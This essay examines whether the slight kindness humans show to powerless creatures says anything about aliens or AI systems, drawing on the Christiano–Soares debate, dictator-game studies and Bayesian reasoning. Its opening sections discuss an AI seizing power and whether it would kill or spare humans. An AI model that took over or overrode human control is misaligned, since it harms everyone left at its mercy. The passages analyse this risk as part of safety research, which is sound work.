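# Inferring how common kindness is across minds from one evolved lineage

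## The question, and what counts as kindness

People often care, at least a little, about creatures that can do nothing for them in return. They carry spiders out of the house, give money to animal shelters and set land aside for wildlife. Humans are also the only known species to have built a technological civilization. Some writers infer from these two facts that perhaps other minds that build civilizations are somewhat kind too.

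This inference faces what philosophers and scientists call the n=1 problem, the difficulty of generalizing about a class from its only known member. The problem would arise even if everyone agreed about what the human case shows. People disagree about that too, partly because "kind" and "other minds" can each mean several things.

### Where the question comes from

The recent version of the argument grew out of a dispute about artificial intelligence. In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, wrote an essay about the human wish that strangers, animals and even alien minds should get what they want. He argued that this wish, however broad, is still a human value, and that an AI would not come to share it just by being intelligent. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue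 what people intend), did not dispute that intelligence alone might fail to produce such values. He objected to a stronger claim he thought the essay implied, that an AI which seized power would care so little about humans that it would kill them all for their raw materials. He replied that humans, the one example of a smart mind, do give some small weight to the wishes of weaker creatures, and he questioned why anyone should be confident that an AI would give a million times less. Even so, he put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent.

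Soares agreed that small amounts of kindness could matter. He wrote that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying existing weak agents in precisely the right way, the humans now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future, but he did not expect that to happen.

An older version of the question belongs to SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Radio searches have often assumed that some distant civilization devotes large resources to beacons for listeners it has never met. Vakoch (2014), in *Extraterrestrial Altruism*, brought together anthropologists, biologists, philosophers and others to examine that assumption and to ask whether we should expect altruism to evolve elsewhere at all. In Centauri Dreams' *SETI and Altruism* (2020), Keith Cooper argued that the familiar biological reasons for helping don't hold over interstellar distances, because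 aliens are not our relatives and a reply that takes centuries to arrive would do little to benefit the sender. A beacon would therefore have to come from something closer to selfless concern, or from an unusual motive such as a wish to spread a religion. The answer matters to people who want to send messages as well as to those who listen, because a sender risks reaching someone unkind.

### Ants, traders and beetles

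Cooper complained that astronomers who predict altruistic aliens tend to confuse altruism with being nice. Altruism has two established meanings, and neither exactly matches kindness in the sense that concerns Christiano and Soares.

Evolutionary altruism is behaviour that lowers the actor's reproductive success and raises another's, whether or not the actor wants to help. Biologists measure the costs and benefits in expected offspring, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains, so a creature with no conscious thoughts can qualify. A sterile worker ant is the extreme case, since it leaves no young and spends its life defending the nest, finding food and tending the queen's larvae. In the Brazilian ant *Forelius pusillus*, according to The Brains Blog's *1. Altruism in nature*, some workers seal the nest from the outside at the end of each day and then die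 in the cold of the night. Because a sterile worker has no reproduction left to lose, one could reasonably place the cost earlier, when a larva that might have become a queen grew into a worker.

Psychological altruism is wanting another's good for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* explains "for its own sake" by separating instrumental desires from ultimate ones. Someone who wants an espresso and believes the best espresso is on Main Street will want to go to Main Street. That desire is instrumental because she wants to go there only to get the espresso. An ultimate desire does not depend on a further desire, and a psychological altruist has at least one ultimate desire for somebody else's well-being.

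Neither kind of altruism implies the other. The ant shows that evolutionary altruism doesn't require desires. A parent who loves a child for the child's own sake is a psychological altruist, but helping one's offspring usually increases one's own reproductive success, so it is not altruistic in the evolutionary sense.

A trader may keep his promises because a reputation for honesty brings in customers. His customers benefit, but he wants them to benefit only as a means to profit. Animals can behave in a similar way without any commercial reasoning. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that an animal can benefit from helping an unrelated one if the favour is likely to be returned, an idea he named reciprocal altruism. One of his examples concerns large reef fish that let small cleaner fish feed on the parasites in their mouths. When a predator attacks, the large fish sometimes waits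 for the cleaner to swim out before it flees, though swallowing the cleaner would be quicker. Trivers's explanation was that the large fish returns to the same cleaner many times and does better if the cleaner lives, though an observer might take its restraint for tenderness towards the weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the behaviour is not evolutionary altruism either, because the large fish gains from it over a whole lifetime.

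A sense of duty, like a desire for profit, can make a promise-keeper look more altruistic than he is. A man who returns a borrowed book on time only because he gave his word acts morally, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* does not count his act as altruistic, because he is thinking of his obligation and not of the lender's good.

A woman finds a beetle struggling in her bath and lifts it out. The beetle will never repay her and could not have punished her for turning on the tap. If she lifts it out because it is trying to escape and she would like it to succeed, she acts for its sake. The rescue takes a few seconds and doesn't reduce the number of children she has, but altruism in the psychological sense requires no sacrifice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sick man who rings the box office so that someone else can use his theatre ticket.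 The woman's act can still be altruistic if she also dislikes dead beetles in the bath, since a single act can have both selfish and altruistic motives.

The beetle's rescuer is close to what Christiano had in mind. He used "kindness", for want of a better word, to mean caring about whatever weak agents exist. More fully, kindness is giving some weight, however small, to what existing weak agents want, when they have no power to reward or punish. The condition about power excludes the honest trader and the reef fish. The word "existing" excludes a mind that would replace the creatures it finds with others it likes better. Christiano's example was a person who only enjoys how cows look, and would enjoy well-made cow-shaped objects even more. Such a person does not care whether the actual cows get what they want.

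The word "want" marks a less obvious difference from psychological altruism, which aims at another's good rather than at what the other wants. A mother may believe that her grown son would benefit from her advice and still hold it back because the decision is his. She gives his wishes more weight than what she thinks is good for him. This difference could be enormous when a strong species deals with a weak one, because a strong species with firm opinions about the good life might remake the weak one against its will. This is one reason Soares doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense.

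### A millionth and a trillionth

Christiano treated an agent's kindness as a quantity, the share of its resources it would spend helping weak agents get what they want. He thought it safe to say that humanity as a whole would give much more than a millionth. He understood Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky to be about 90 percent confident that an AI would give less than a trillionth.

A millionth is a million times as much as a trillionth. The world economy produces roughly 100 trillion dollars of goods and services a year. A millionth of that is 100 million dollars, enough to run a large charity, and a trillionth is 100 dollars. For a much richer agent, even a trillionth could be generous. A civilization that captured the Sun's whole output and gave away a trillionth of it would be giving nearly twenty times the power humanity now uses. A millionth would be about two thousand times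 all the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

Neither figure describes a mostly benevolent agent. An agent with a degree of kindness of one millionth devotes the other 999,999 parts to something else, and may do terrible harm in pursuing it. Christiano acknowledged that people kill cows when doing so meaningfully helps them get something else they want, and claimed only that they would not do it for arbitrarily trivial reasons. So a tiny degree of kindness makes a difference mainly where the agent can help, or refrain from harm, while giving up almost nothing. It gives little protection to a creature that stands in the way of something the agent wants more. An agent with this much kindness could also be spiteful, a possibility Christiano expressly left out of his argument.

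The low threshold also makes the claim easier to satisfy. Prevalence is the fraction of minds in a stated population that are kind to a stated degree. Every mind that would give a millionth would also give a trillionth, so prevalence stays level or rises as the required degree falls. Benevolent species could therefore be very rare even if slightly kind ones are common, and evidence about how common slightly kind species are may be almost no help in estimating how common benevolent ones are.

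The measure is somewhat imprecise. Christiano also described it as the weight that kindness has among an agent's preferences, which can differ from the share of resources the agent spends on it. Soares objected that an agent might give real weight to a goal and still spend nothing on it, if the same resources would do more for a similar goal that it likes better. For a whole species, the share is also collective. If everyone had the same income, and one person in a thousand gave away a thousandth of hers, the species would give away a millionth of its income even though 999 people in every thousand gave nothing.

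### Which other minds?

A conclusion about "other minds" needs a target population, meaning the minds about which one draws the conclusion, as opposed to those one has observed. Writers on this subject move between at least four:

- **All evolved intelligent species.** This is the widest biological class. It includes clever animals that never make a tool, on Earth or anywhere else.
- **Species that build technological civilizations.** Humans are the only known member. If large-scale cooperation among strangers is necessary for building a civilization, these species might be kinder than intelligent species in general.
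- **Civilizations that survive.** SETI is mostly about these, since a civilization that destroys itself soon after inventing radio is unlikely to be heard. A popular argument holds that warlike civilizations wipe themselves out and the survivors must be peaceful. Cooper answered in Centauri Dreams that a civilization could live at peace with itself and still be malevolent towards life on other planets.
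- **AI systems.** Engineers train these systems; they do not descend from a line of organisms that natural selection shaped. Humans are not members of this class at all, so any inference from humans to AI systems has to go by analogy.

Kindness can be much more common in one population than in another. Suppose there are a thousand intelligent species, of which 100 are kind to some small degree. If half of the kind species build civilizations but only a tenth of the others do, there will be 50 kind civilizations and 90 unkind ones. Kindness would then have a prevalence of 10 percent among intelligent species but about 36 percent among civilizations. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a species that built a civilization can't simply be treated as representative of all intelligent species.

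The phrase "one lineage" can be read broadly or narrowly. A lineage is a line of descent from a common ancestor. All known life on Earth has such an ancestor, so in the broad sense biologists have only ever observed one lineage, which includes ants, vampire bats and humans. Other animals then supply no fully independent cases, because they all inherited the same cellular and genetic machinery and evolved on the same planet. In the narrow sense, the lineage is the human branch alone, and other animals might supply additional cases if their helpful habits evolved separately from ours. In either sense, eight billion humans do not count as eight billion independent observations. They share nearly all of their evolutionary history, so finding one more kind person provides very little evidence about what would have evolved somewhere else.

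### Priors and Bayes factors

In probability theory, how far one case should move an opinion depends on two quantities. The prior is the probability a person gives a hypothesis before taking the observation into account. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under another.

Suppose you work in a room without windows and think there is a 20 percent chance that it is raining. A colleague comes in with a wet coat. Suppose also that people arrive with wet coats 90 percent of the time when it rains and 3 percent of the time when it does not. The Bayes factor is 90 divided by 3, or 30. Your prior odds of rain were 1 to 4, and multiplying by 30 gives 30 to 4, or a probability of about 88 percent. If your colleague had only been carrying a dry umbrella, which cautious people do on 60 percent of wet days and 40 percent of dry ones, the factor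 would have been 1.5 and your estimate would have risen only to 27 percent.

The observation is that humans are slightly kind, and the rival hypotheses are that such kindness is common or rare in the target population. Humans are more likely to be kind if kindness is common, so the observation favours that hypothesis, unless people have singled out kindness only because they happen to have it. How much it shifts someone's final opinion depends heavily on their prior. A Bayes factor of 100 would move a person from even odds to 99 percent confidence that slight kindness is common, but would move a person who started at one in a million only to about one in ten thousand. Christiano thought nobody had good grounds for starting that low.

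## What the human case shows

The Bayes factor calculation starts from the observation that humans are slightly kind. Soares doubts this. He grants that people may feel concern for fish and cows, but he doubts that they want these creatures to get what they themselves want. If he is right, the inference fails because the only known case lacks the trait.

### Do people want what the cow wants?

Christiano relied on everyday observation. In an exchange that appears in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, he argued that people try to understand what actual cows want and act on it a little. He also claimed that humanity would give weak agents much more than a millionth of its resources. He offered no calculation for this, but the threshold is low. The RSPCA, a British animal charity, alone spends more than a millionth of world output, and rich governments spend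 well over 100 billion dollars a year on foreign aid.

Not all of this spending is kindness in the defined sense. Someone who pays to protect tigers may mostly want a world with tigers in it, and conservationists sometimes shoot the goats on an island to save its rare plants. A vet who neuters a stray cat acts for the good of cats, but does not give that cat something it wants. Foreign aid often serves the donor's trade or diplomacy. Still, if donors used only a thousandth of that aid to give poor people what they wanted, expecting nothing in return, that would meet Christiano's threshold.

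Soares preferred the word "pseudokindness" because he thought "kindness" carried too many associations, and he doubted that humans have even a millionth of it. He wrote that he might spend five dollars to satisfy the wishes of all the fish, unless the same money could satisfy them in a way that eventually led the fish to learn the meaning of friendship. He expected people to treat a young alien species similarly. They could grant the aliens' wishes, leave them alone to mature or teach them about friendship, and Soares guessed that they would teach, which is help based on the helper's idea of a good life.

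Soares also thought that a sincere attempt to give others what they want could easily go wrong. A strong species might grant the wishes that weak creatures express, those it infers from their behaviour, or those they would have if they knew more and thought for longer, and these can conflict. He asked whether an agent that set out to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up. He pointed out that many teenagers have foolish philosophies and might commit themselves to one permanently if someone gave them the power. Creatures with inconsistent preferences might agree to every step of a process and end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start.

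Christiano thought this set the standard too high, because most people who find that a creature hates their help will try something else. He allowed that some utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, might "help" humans in a way that most humans would consider as bad as murder, but he thought them unusual. He imagined members of a weaker species discussing the arrival of humans who have no reason to kill them. One hopes the humans will leave them a trillionth of the universe, and another is sure the humans will impose a transformation as bad as death. Christiano found the first outcome more realistic, because respecting someone's preferences usually involves some respect for their independence. Vladimir Nesov, also in the thread, suggested that this kind of care is, to a first approximation, strict non-intervention, with some resources left for the weak agents to use.

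Human history contains examples of both attitudes. For about a century, Canada took Indigenous children from their families and put them in boarding schools that tried to remove their languages and customs. Many of the officials and clergy believed they were doing the children good. India forbids outsiders to approach North Sentinel Island, whose people have shot arrows at visitors. The ban also protects the islanders from disease, but it roughly matches what they seem to want, and India gives up very little by keeping it.

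Soares's examples show that people have ambitions of their own for the creatures they help. They don't show that people give no weight to what those creatures want, and the definition requires only some weight. So the premise holds in a weak form. Many people will sometimes respect the wishes of powerless creatures when doing so requires little sacrifice. It doesn't follow that a weak species would be glad to have met them. Soares changed his view slightly during the exchange. He came to think that concern for existing agents might arise often enough to give at least a one in 1,000 chance that an AI with more or less random goals would keep people alive and reshape them. He remained much more sceptical that it would treat them well.

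### Games with real money

Economists and anthropologists have tested human generosity with games. In the dictator game, an experimenter gives one player money and lets her pass any part of it to an anonymous second player, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the offer, and if he does, neither player gets anything. The dictator game is the closer test of kindness, because a player in the ultimatum game may be generous only to avoid a refusal.

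Nearly all the early players were university students. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2001), in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, therefore took the games to 15 small-scale societies in 12 countries, including foragers, nomadic herders and small farmers. The stake in the ultimatum game was worth a day or two's wages, and the researchers excluded anyone who seemed not to understand the rules. If everyone cared only about money and knew that everyone else did too, the first player would offer the smallest possible amount and the second would accept it. No society behaved this way, and average offers ranged from 26 percent of the stake among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 percent among the Lamelara, a whale-hunting people in Indonesia.

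Fear of refusal explains some of these offers but not most. The Ache of Paraguay refused none of 51 offers, yet 94 percent of Ache players offered more than 40 percent of the stake. In almost every group where the researchers could estimate the most profitable offer for the first player, the average offer was higher. The exception was the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, who refused about a quarter of all offers and whose offers were close to the most profitable amount. Hadza hunters share a lot of meat in daily life, but many look for ways to avoid sharing and do it only because they fear gossip and exclusion.

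The researchers ran the dictator game in only three of the societies. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, everyone gave something, and the average gift was 32 percent of the stake. The most common gift was half the stake among the Orma of Kenya and a tenth among the Hadza. In *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) reviewed earlier experiments and noted that students usually give 20 to 30 percent on average, though their most common choice is to give nothing.

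Larger collections of dictator games give similar figures. *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda* (Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues, 2020) pooled 17 studies from different societies and found an average gift of 35.4 percent. It also reanalysed 445 results from an earlier survey, whose players were mostly Westerners of student age, and found an average of 27.7 percent.

In *Economic models are not evolutionary models* (2005), Roger Sullivan and Henry Lyle doubted that players in small, close-knit groups could really be anonymous. A player who thinks the neighbours will find out may give to improve his reputation, so these numbers may not measure kindness alone. Henrich and colleagues had considered this possibility, and in many of the societies their conversations with players convinced them that people did not expect their choices to become public.

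The researchers who ran the games thought that players had looked for a familiar situation that resembled the game and behaved as they would there. An Ache hunter leaves his kill quietly at the edge of the camp, often claiming to have caught nothing, and others find the meat and share it out. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, a large gift puts the receiver in debt and in a lower position, and players there often refused offers of more than half the stake. Differences between societies in how much people gained from working together and how much they relied on markets accounted for 68 percent of the variation in average offers. Age, sex and relative wealth explained almost nothing. So the games may partly measure local customs, and a person can follow a custom of sharing without caring much about the recipient.

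The use of cash is less of a worry, because Polish and Tsimane' players in *Money, Food, and Daily Life Objects Are Similarly Shared* were equally willing to share money, food and small household objects with an unknown partner. A bigger problem is that every recipient in the cross-cultural games was human, and usually from the player's own community. Giving a neighbour 28 percent of an unexpected windfall isn't comparable to a species spending a millionth of everything it owns on whatever weak agents exist. The games do show that some willingness to give without reward is widespread among humans, but the 15 societies aren't independent cases, because they all belong to one species.

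### The Ik

The Ik farm, keep bees, hunt and gather in the mountains of northeastern Uganda. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull lived among them at various times between 1964 and 1967, and in *The Mountain People* (1972) he called them "the loveless people". He described small children whose families had abandoned them to starve and people who snatched food from the old, as Scientific American recounted in *Is a More Generous Society Possible?*. He thought the Ik had adapted to scarcity by developing a culture of selfishness. He found it so repugnant that he wanted the government to round them up, split them into groups of about ten regardless of kinship, and settle the groups too far away for anyone to return.

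The book reached a wide audience. The Royal Shakespeare Company performed a play based on it, and the anthropologist Margaret Mead praised it as an account of a people who had become "monstrous beyond belief". Richard Dawkins used the "utter selfishness" of the Ik in *The Selfish Gene* to illustrate how much human cultures differ. Few researchers checked Turnbull's claims in the field, partly because the area is remote and often dangerous. The linguist Bernd Heine worked there for two months in 1983 and found the Ik so unlike the book's description that he sometimes felt he was dealing with a different people.

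Turnbull lived among the Ik during the drought and famine of 1965 and 1966. Several of the children and old people he knew died, and the Ik still remember 1966 as an especially bad year. Cathryn Townsend worked in the area between 2016 and 2018 and saw households share food, water, beer and clothing every day. The Ik have a saying that it is good to share, and many believe that earth spirits bring misfortune to people who don't. The community had even taken in a widow and her baby from the Turkana, a neighbouring people who often raid the Ik.

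Townsend and colleagues then asked 120 Ik adults from 18 villages to play the dictator game with 2,000 Ugandan shillings each, about a day's wage, in twenty coins. Each of the game's four versions had 30 players. In the plain version, players gave an anonymous member of their community 23.3 percent on average. When the researchers described the recipient as someone in need, perhaps old and hungry, the average was 27.8 percent, according to their 2021 correction. A third group first answered questions about the earth spirits, and a fourth group both answered the questions and heard the description of need. Only the fourth group gave significantly more than the plain-version group. The average gift across all four groups was about 30 percent.

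The researchers calculated from the spread of the 17 earlier studies that the average in a new study should fall between 18.9 and 51.9 percent. The Ik result for the plain version is within this range, though near the lower end, and the range is wide enough to include a fairly stingy people too. The players were also whichever adults happened to be in the village when Townsend arrived. The games make Turnbull's account of a uniquely selfish culture very hard to believe, but they don't prove that the Ik are especially generous.

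Some of what the Ik call sharing is not kindness in the defined sense. One man explained that anyone who keeps his whole granary to himself will still run out of food in the hungry season, and then nobody will share with him. Sharing for that reason is sensible insurance, and sharing out of fear of the spirits is also selfish. Giving in the plain version of the game comes closer to kindness because it brought no such reward, but the recipient was still a fellow villager or someone much like one.

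Townsend and her colleagues accepted that Turnbull may have accurately described what he saw. They attributed the behavior to starvation, which had left people physically unable to cooperate, and compared it to the cannibalism of the Irish famine in the 1840s, which nobody treats as part of Irish culture. The Ik themselves reject the idea that scarcity makes them selfish, since they expect people to share more in the hungry season. Townsend was harsher in Baylor University's *'Selfish and Loveless' Society in Uganda Really Is Not*, where she called Turnbull's research flawed, so he may have observed the Ik poorly as well as at an unusually bad time.

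Turnbull saw one people during a disaster and mistook its effects for their character. This mistake is hard to avoid with only one observation, because telling a lasting trait from a temporary effect requires seeing the same people in other circumstances. Heine and Townsend could go back to Uganda and look again, but nobody can do the same check for humanity as a whole, because there is no second human species with a different history to observe.

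The same mistake can also lead to an overestimate. A visitor who knew humans only from a rich suburb might think their kindness more robust than it is, because animal shelters and nature reserves mostly depend on people who have enough to eat, and prosperity on the present scale is very recent. Christiano's claim holds up fairly well against this objection, because it concerns help that requires almost no sacrifice, and a starving person has very little she can give up that easily. But an intelligent species that always lived on the edge of famine might seldom show whatever kindness it had.

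### Cruelty and indifference

People have also been cruel when they were well fed. In the sixteenth century, Londoners paid to watch dogs attack chained bears. Nazi Germany murdered about six million Jews while millions of its citizens helped or looked away. The philosopher Spinoza accepted that animals have feelings and still thought people were entitled to use them as they pleased.

Some of this is compatible with slight kindness, which need not restrain an agent with much to gain from doing harm. The treatment of the bear is harder to reconcile with it, because the spectators had come to see the bear suffer and so gave its wishes a negative weight. Christiano reasonably set spite aside, but a weak species that met humans would have to worry about it, since a population can devote a millionth of its resources to kindness and more than that to cruelty.

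The treatment of hens tests a different part of his claim, that people won't kill or harm animals for arbitrarily trivial reasons. Keeping hens out of cages usually adds no more than a few cents to the cost of an egg, yet most of the world's laying hens live in cages, which looks like great harm for a small benefit. But in 2018, about 63 percent of California's voters approved a law banning the sale of eggs from caged hens, though many of them had probably bought such eggs recently. Much of human kindness seems to have no effect until someone draws attention to the victim, so a species could have plenty of kindness and still do a great deal of damage through inattention.

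Concern for others also tends to weaken outside the group. The Machiguenga rarely cooperate or share beyond the family. These limits vary between groups, and some people extend their concern to insects. But the evidence of human kindness is strongest for help given to neighbours and weakest for help given to strange creatures, the kind that would matter most if humans met another intelligent species.

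Some people feel little concern even for their neighbours. Psychologists call a personality with very little empathy or remorse, often combined with a willingness to manipulate others, psychopathy. People with psychopathic traits can reason, plan and talk as well as anyone else, so human-level intelligence does not guarantee concern for others. They also belong to a species in which such concern is common, which suggests that fairly small differences in genes or upbringing can remove most of it and leave intelligence intact.

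This doesn't show that a whole species could get by without concern for others. Soares pointed out in *Niceness is unnatural* that sociopathy, a term often used for much the same condition as psychopathy, has not spread to the whole human population. His explanation was that humans can detect people who don't really care about them, and that such people do less well as a result. A psychopath also lives among people who keep most of their promises and look after his children. Nobody knows whether a population of only psychopaths could build a city or a radio telescope.

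### Would kindness survive long reflection?

Everything so far concerns people as they are now. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where Christiano and Soares had their exchange, argued in the same thread that the idea of kindness would break down if a mind thought about it for long enough and gained enough power to act on its conclusions. He asked why creatures that happen to exist should count for more than all the creatures that could exist. He thought it more likely than not that he himself would end up giving no special consideration to those alive in 2022.

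Christiano asked whether Habryka meant that humans, after enough thought, would want to destroy existing creatures and replace them with something better. Habryka rejected this summary. He compared kindness to the belief that a continuous stream of consciousness matters, which might not survive once people could copy themselves and edit their memories. He also compared it to concern for the gods. A person from an earlier age might find it strange that his descendants do nothing for the gods in the sky, but they have stopped because they no longer think "gods" refers to anything real, not because they have become callous. Habryka said he didn't know what it means for a rat to want something. He suspected that words like "agent", "existing" and "preferences" would turn out to be similarly confused, and that different minds would replace them in different ways.

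Christiano replied that this was a claim about human nature, and that most people would be sceptical of it. He didn't believe that humans, given time to reflect, would eliminate 99 percent of their kindness to existing agents. Even after a loss that large, a species whose kindness began at a millionth would keep a hundred-millionth, which is ten thousand times the trillionth that Christiano used as his lower figure.

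Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, found it implausible that reflective humans would kill people who wanted to keep living. He could imagine agreeing to end copies of himself to free resources for something better, but only because he would accept that outcome for himself. He added that many people will make bargains and binding commitments before they finish reflecting, so their present preferences might still matter even if they later abandon those preferences.

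Habryka's comparison with gods is less troubling if the weak creatures need only simple things. People may never agree on whether a fish wants pleasure, a natural habitat or just to be left alone, but on any of these views, killing the fish is usually worse than leaving it in a healthy river. His point about possible creatures is harder to answer because it challenges the restriction to "existing" creatures. A mind that gave equal weight to every creature it might create would consider existing ones a poor use of matter.

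Human reflection so far gives limited guidance. Over the last few centuries, arguments have helped to extend concern to slaves, foreigners and animals, which supports Christiano's view. But a few of the philosophers who have thought hardest about the matter believe that replacing existing beings with happier ones could be an improvement. People have also been reflecting for only a few thousand years at most, and none of them had the power to remake a planet. If the target population is civilizations that have had both the time and the power, humans are not yet an example.

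## How far one observation can move an estimate

People who agree that humans are slightly kind can still reasonably draw different conclusions about other species, because they start with different priors about how common kindness is and how much intelligent species vary.

### Mill's question

The philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic* (1843), asked why one instance is sometimes enough for a generalization while an enormous number sometimes is not. When a careful chemist reports the properties of a new substance after a single experiment, people expect every other sample to behave the same way. People had seen countless crows, all black, but Mill thought that one reliable witness who had caught a grey crow in some unexplored region should outweigh all those sightings. He wrote that anyone who could explain the difference had solved the problem of induction.

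How far one observation moves an estimate depends largely on background knowledge about which things vary. People know that samples of a pure substance tend to behave alike and that animals of one species can differ in colour. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this in 1955 with an example about bags of marbles, which *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) retells. Someone empties several bags and finds that some contain only black marbles and others only white ones. He then draws one black marble from a new bag and concludes that all the marbles in it are black. He could infer little from that marble alone, but he has learned from the other bags that each bag has a single colour. Goodman called a belief like this an overhypothesis.

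In 1983 the psychologist Richard Nisbett and three colleagues tested whether ordinary people reason this way. They asked 46 University of Michigan students to imagine exploring a little-known Pacific island. The students read about a rare element called floridium that conducted electricity, a blue bird called a shreeble, and a man from the Barratos tribe who was brown and obese. Some students read about one example of each, and others about three or twenty with the same properties. They then guessed what percentage of each population had each property.

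The most common guess was 100 percent for the metal's conductivity and the tribe's skin colour, even after one example. The students guessed lower for the bird's colour and the tribe's obesity, even after twenty examples. Thirty-one of the 46 students explained their answer about conductivity by saying that samples of an element are alike, and 31 explained their answer about obesity by saying that people in a tribe differ.

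Kemp and colleagues built a mathematical model of this kind of learning and gave it invented records of twenty members from each of twenty tribes. Every tribe had a single skin colour, brown in half the tribes and white in the others. In the model, one brown member of a new tribe was then almost as informative as twenty. Obesity rates were between 10 and 40 percent in every tribe, and one obese member of a new tribe was not enough to suggest that most of the tribe was obese. A simpler model, which could not learn how much tribes vary, gave the same estimate for a new tribe in both cases.

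Humans are our only sample of intelligent species, and nobody has surveyed another group of intelligent species to see whether its members are alike in kindness. Someone who expects intelligent species to treat the weak similarly must therefore have another reason, such as a theory about what causes kindness.

Ignorance can also make a class seem more uniform than it is. In 1980 the psychologists George Quattrone and Edward Jones showed students at Princeton and Rutgers a video of a young man making a choice, such as whether to wait alone or with other people. The students then guessed how 100 men in the same study had chosen. They generalized more from the one man when they believed he attended the other university. Quattrone and Jones thought this was because people know how varied their own group is but feel free to imagine that outsiders are alike. No one has met any aliens, so it is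 easy to imagine that they are all kind or all ruthless.

### Why a second example would help

Biologists have a similar problem because all known life shares one ancestor, which leaves them with only one example. The philosopher Carol Cleland calls this the N = 1 problem in *Challenges for a Universal Theory of Life* (2019), and she has a scientific reason for worrying about it as well as a logical one. Biochemists have established that living things could differ from familiar life in significant ways at the molecular level, and astrobiologists have explored whether compounds based on elements other than carbon might carry out metabolism and reproduction. If life could easily have been different, the one known case may be unrepresentative.

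The same worry applies to kindness, though philosophers know much less about possible minds than chemists know about possible molecules. Cleland can point to particular chemical alternatives, while a sceptic about kindness can describe an intelligent species without it but can't easily show that such a species would be viable.

A second example of life would help little in learning what all life has in common, because a feature that both examples shared could still be missing from a third. Some philosophers of biology, including Carlos Mariscal, have therefore looked for ways to tell which claims about life might be general without waiting for more examples.

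Scientific American's *Life's Probability Problem* gives much more weight to a second example, because it addresses a different question, how often life arises. It explains that any estimate based on Earth alone mostly reflects the assumptions behind it, a point David Spiegel and Edwin Turner quantified in 2012. Finding life with a separate origin, even elsewhere in the solar system, would show that life is common on a cosmic scale. A second case can therefore be strong evidence that something is common but very weak evidence that it is universal.

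Christiano doesn't have to show that every mind is slightly kind. If even a tenth of minds were, it would be a mistake to feel certain that a particular unknown mind is not.

### The arithmetic of one kind species

A person who doesn't know the prevalence of kindness can spread her belief over all the fractions it might be. Statisticians often describe this spread with a Beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, *a* and *b*. These work roughly like counts of earlier sightings, *a* for kind species and *b* for unkind ones, though they needn't be whole numbers. The average prevalence is *a* divided by *a* + *b*, which is also the probability that the next species, chosen at random, is kind. Meeting a kind species adds one to *a*, and meeting an unkind one adds one to *b*.

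Suppose someone thinks every prevalence of kindness from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. Her prior is Beta(1, 1), with an average of one half. After she observes one species that is kind, her distribution becomes Beta(2, 1), with an average of two-thirds. Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the general rule behind this result in the eighteenth century.

Much of the two-thirds estimate comes from the prior rather than from the one observation. Before seeing any species, this person gave a one-in-1,000 chance that fewer than one species in 1,000 is kind. After the observation, she gives it one chance in a million. Someone who takes extreme rarity seriously would not have started with a uniform prior.

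She might instead start with an average of 1 percent. How far one kind species should move her estimate depends on more than this average, as the last three rows of the table show.

| Prior | Average prevalence before | Average after one kind species |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 67% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | about 2% |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 1% | 10% |
| Beta(0.0001, 0.0099) | 1% | about 99% |

A person with the prior Beta(1, 99) is fairly sure that prevalence is around 1 percent. She sees only about a 1 in 34,000 chance that it is above 10 percent, so she would put finding a kind species down to luck. If her prior is Beta(0.1, 9.9) instead, she thinks it about two-thirds likely that prevalence is below 0.1 percent, but she also sees a 2.4 percent chance that it is above 10 percent. That small chance matters a great deal once she has seen a kind species, because she is much more likely to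 see one if kindness is fairly common.

The prior in the last row is like the one for the metal in the Michigan experiment. Someone with this prior believes that kindness is either almost universal or almost absent, and probably the latter. Observing one kind species is then nearly as informative as a census. This prior would be sensible if kindness depended on a single factor that either all intelligent species have or all of them lack.

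The new averages in the table equal (*mn* + 1) / (*n* + 1), where *m* is the prior average and *n* is the sum of the two Beta numbers. When *n* is large, the new average stays close to *m*, and when *n* is very small, it is close to 1. So a person has to decide how uniform she expects the class to be, as well as how common she expects kindness to be, before she can say what she learns from the human case.

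Suppose instead that a sceptic is weighing two rival theories. On the first, 90 percent of species are kind, and on the second, only one in 1,000 is. She gives the first theory a probability of 0.1 percent and the second 99.9 percent. She then learns that the only species she can examine is kind. This was 900 times more probable on the first theory, so the Bayes factor is 900. Her prior odds of 1 to 999 become 900 to 999, which raises the first theory's probability to about 47 percent. Her estimate that the next species will be kind rises from about 0.2 percent to about 43 percent.

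One observation produces such a large change here because it was so improbable under the second theory. If prevalence under that theory had been 10 percent, the Bayes factor would have been only 9, and the first theory's probability would have ended up just below 1 percent. Finding that one species is kind is strong evidence against the view that kindness is extremely rare, but it hardly helps to decide whether kindness is fairly rare or very common.

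The calculation also leaves out intermediate theories. Suppose the sceptic had given a 10 percent prior probability, taken from the theory of extreme rarity, to a third theory on which one species in twenty is kind. After the observation, the third theory would have a probability of about 74 percent and the other two about 13 percent each. She would no longer favour extreme rarity, but she would still think that most species are unkind. Christiano attributed a similar view to Yudkowsky, that evolved aliens might have something like a 5 percent chance of being nice.

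In the two-theory case, if the sceptic at 47 percent found a second kind species, independent of the first, their credence in the optimistic theory would rise to about 99.9 percent. If the second species were unkind, their credence would fall to about 8 percent.

All these calculations treat humans as a random draw from the population, although only certain kinds of creature can ask how common kindness is. They also treat the observation as certain, so someone who shares Soares's doubts about whether people really care what a cow wants should change their estimate by less than the calculated amount.

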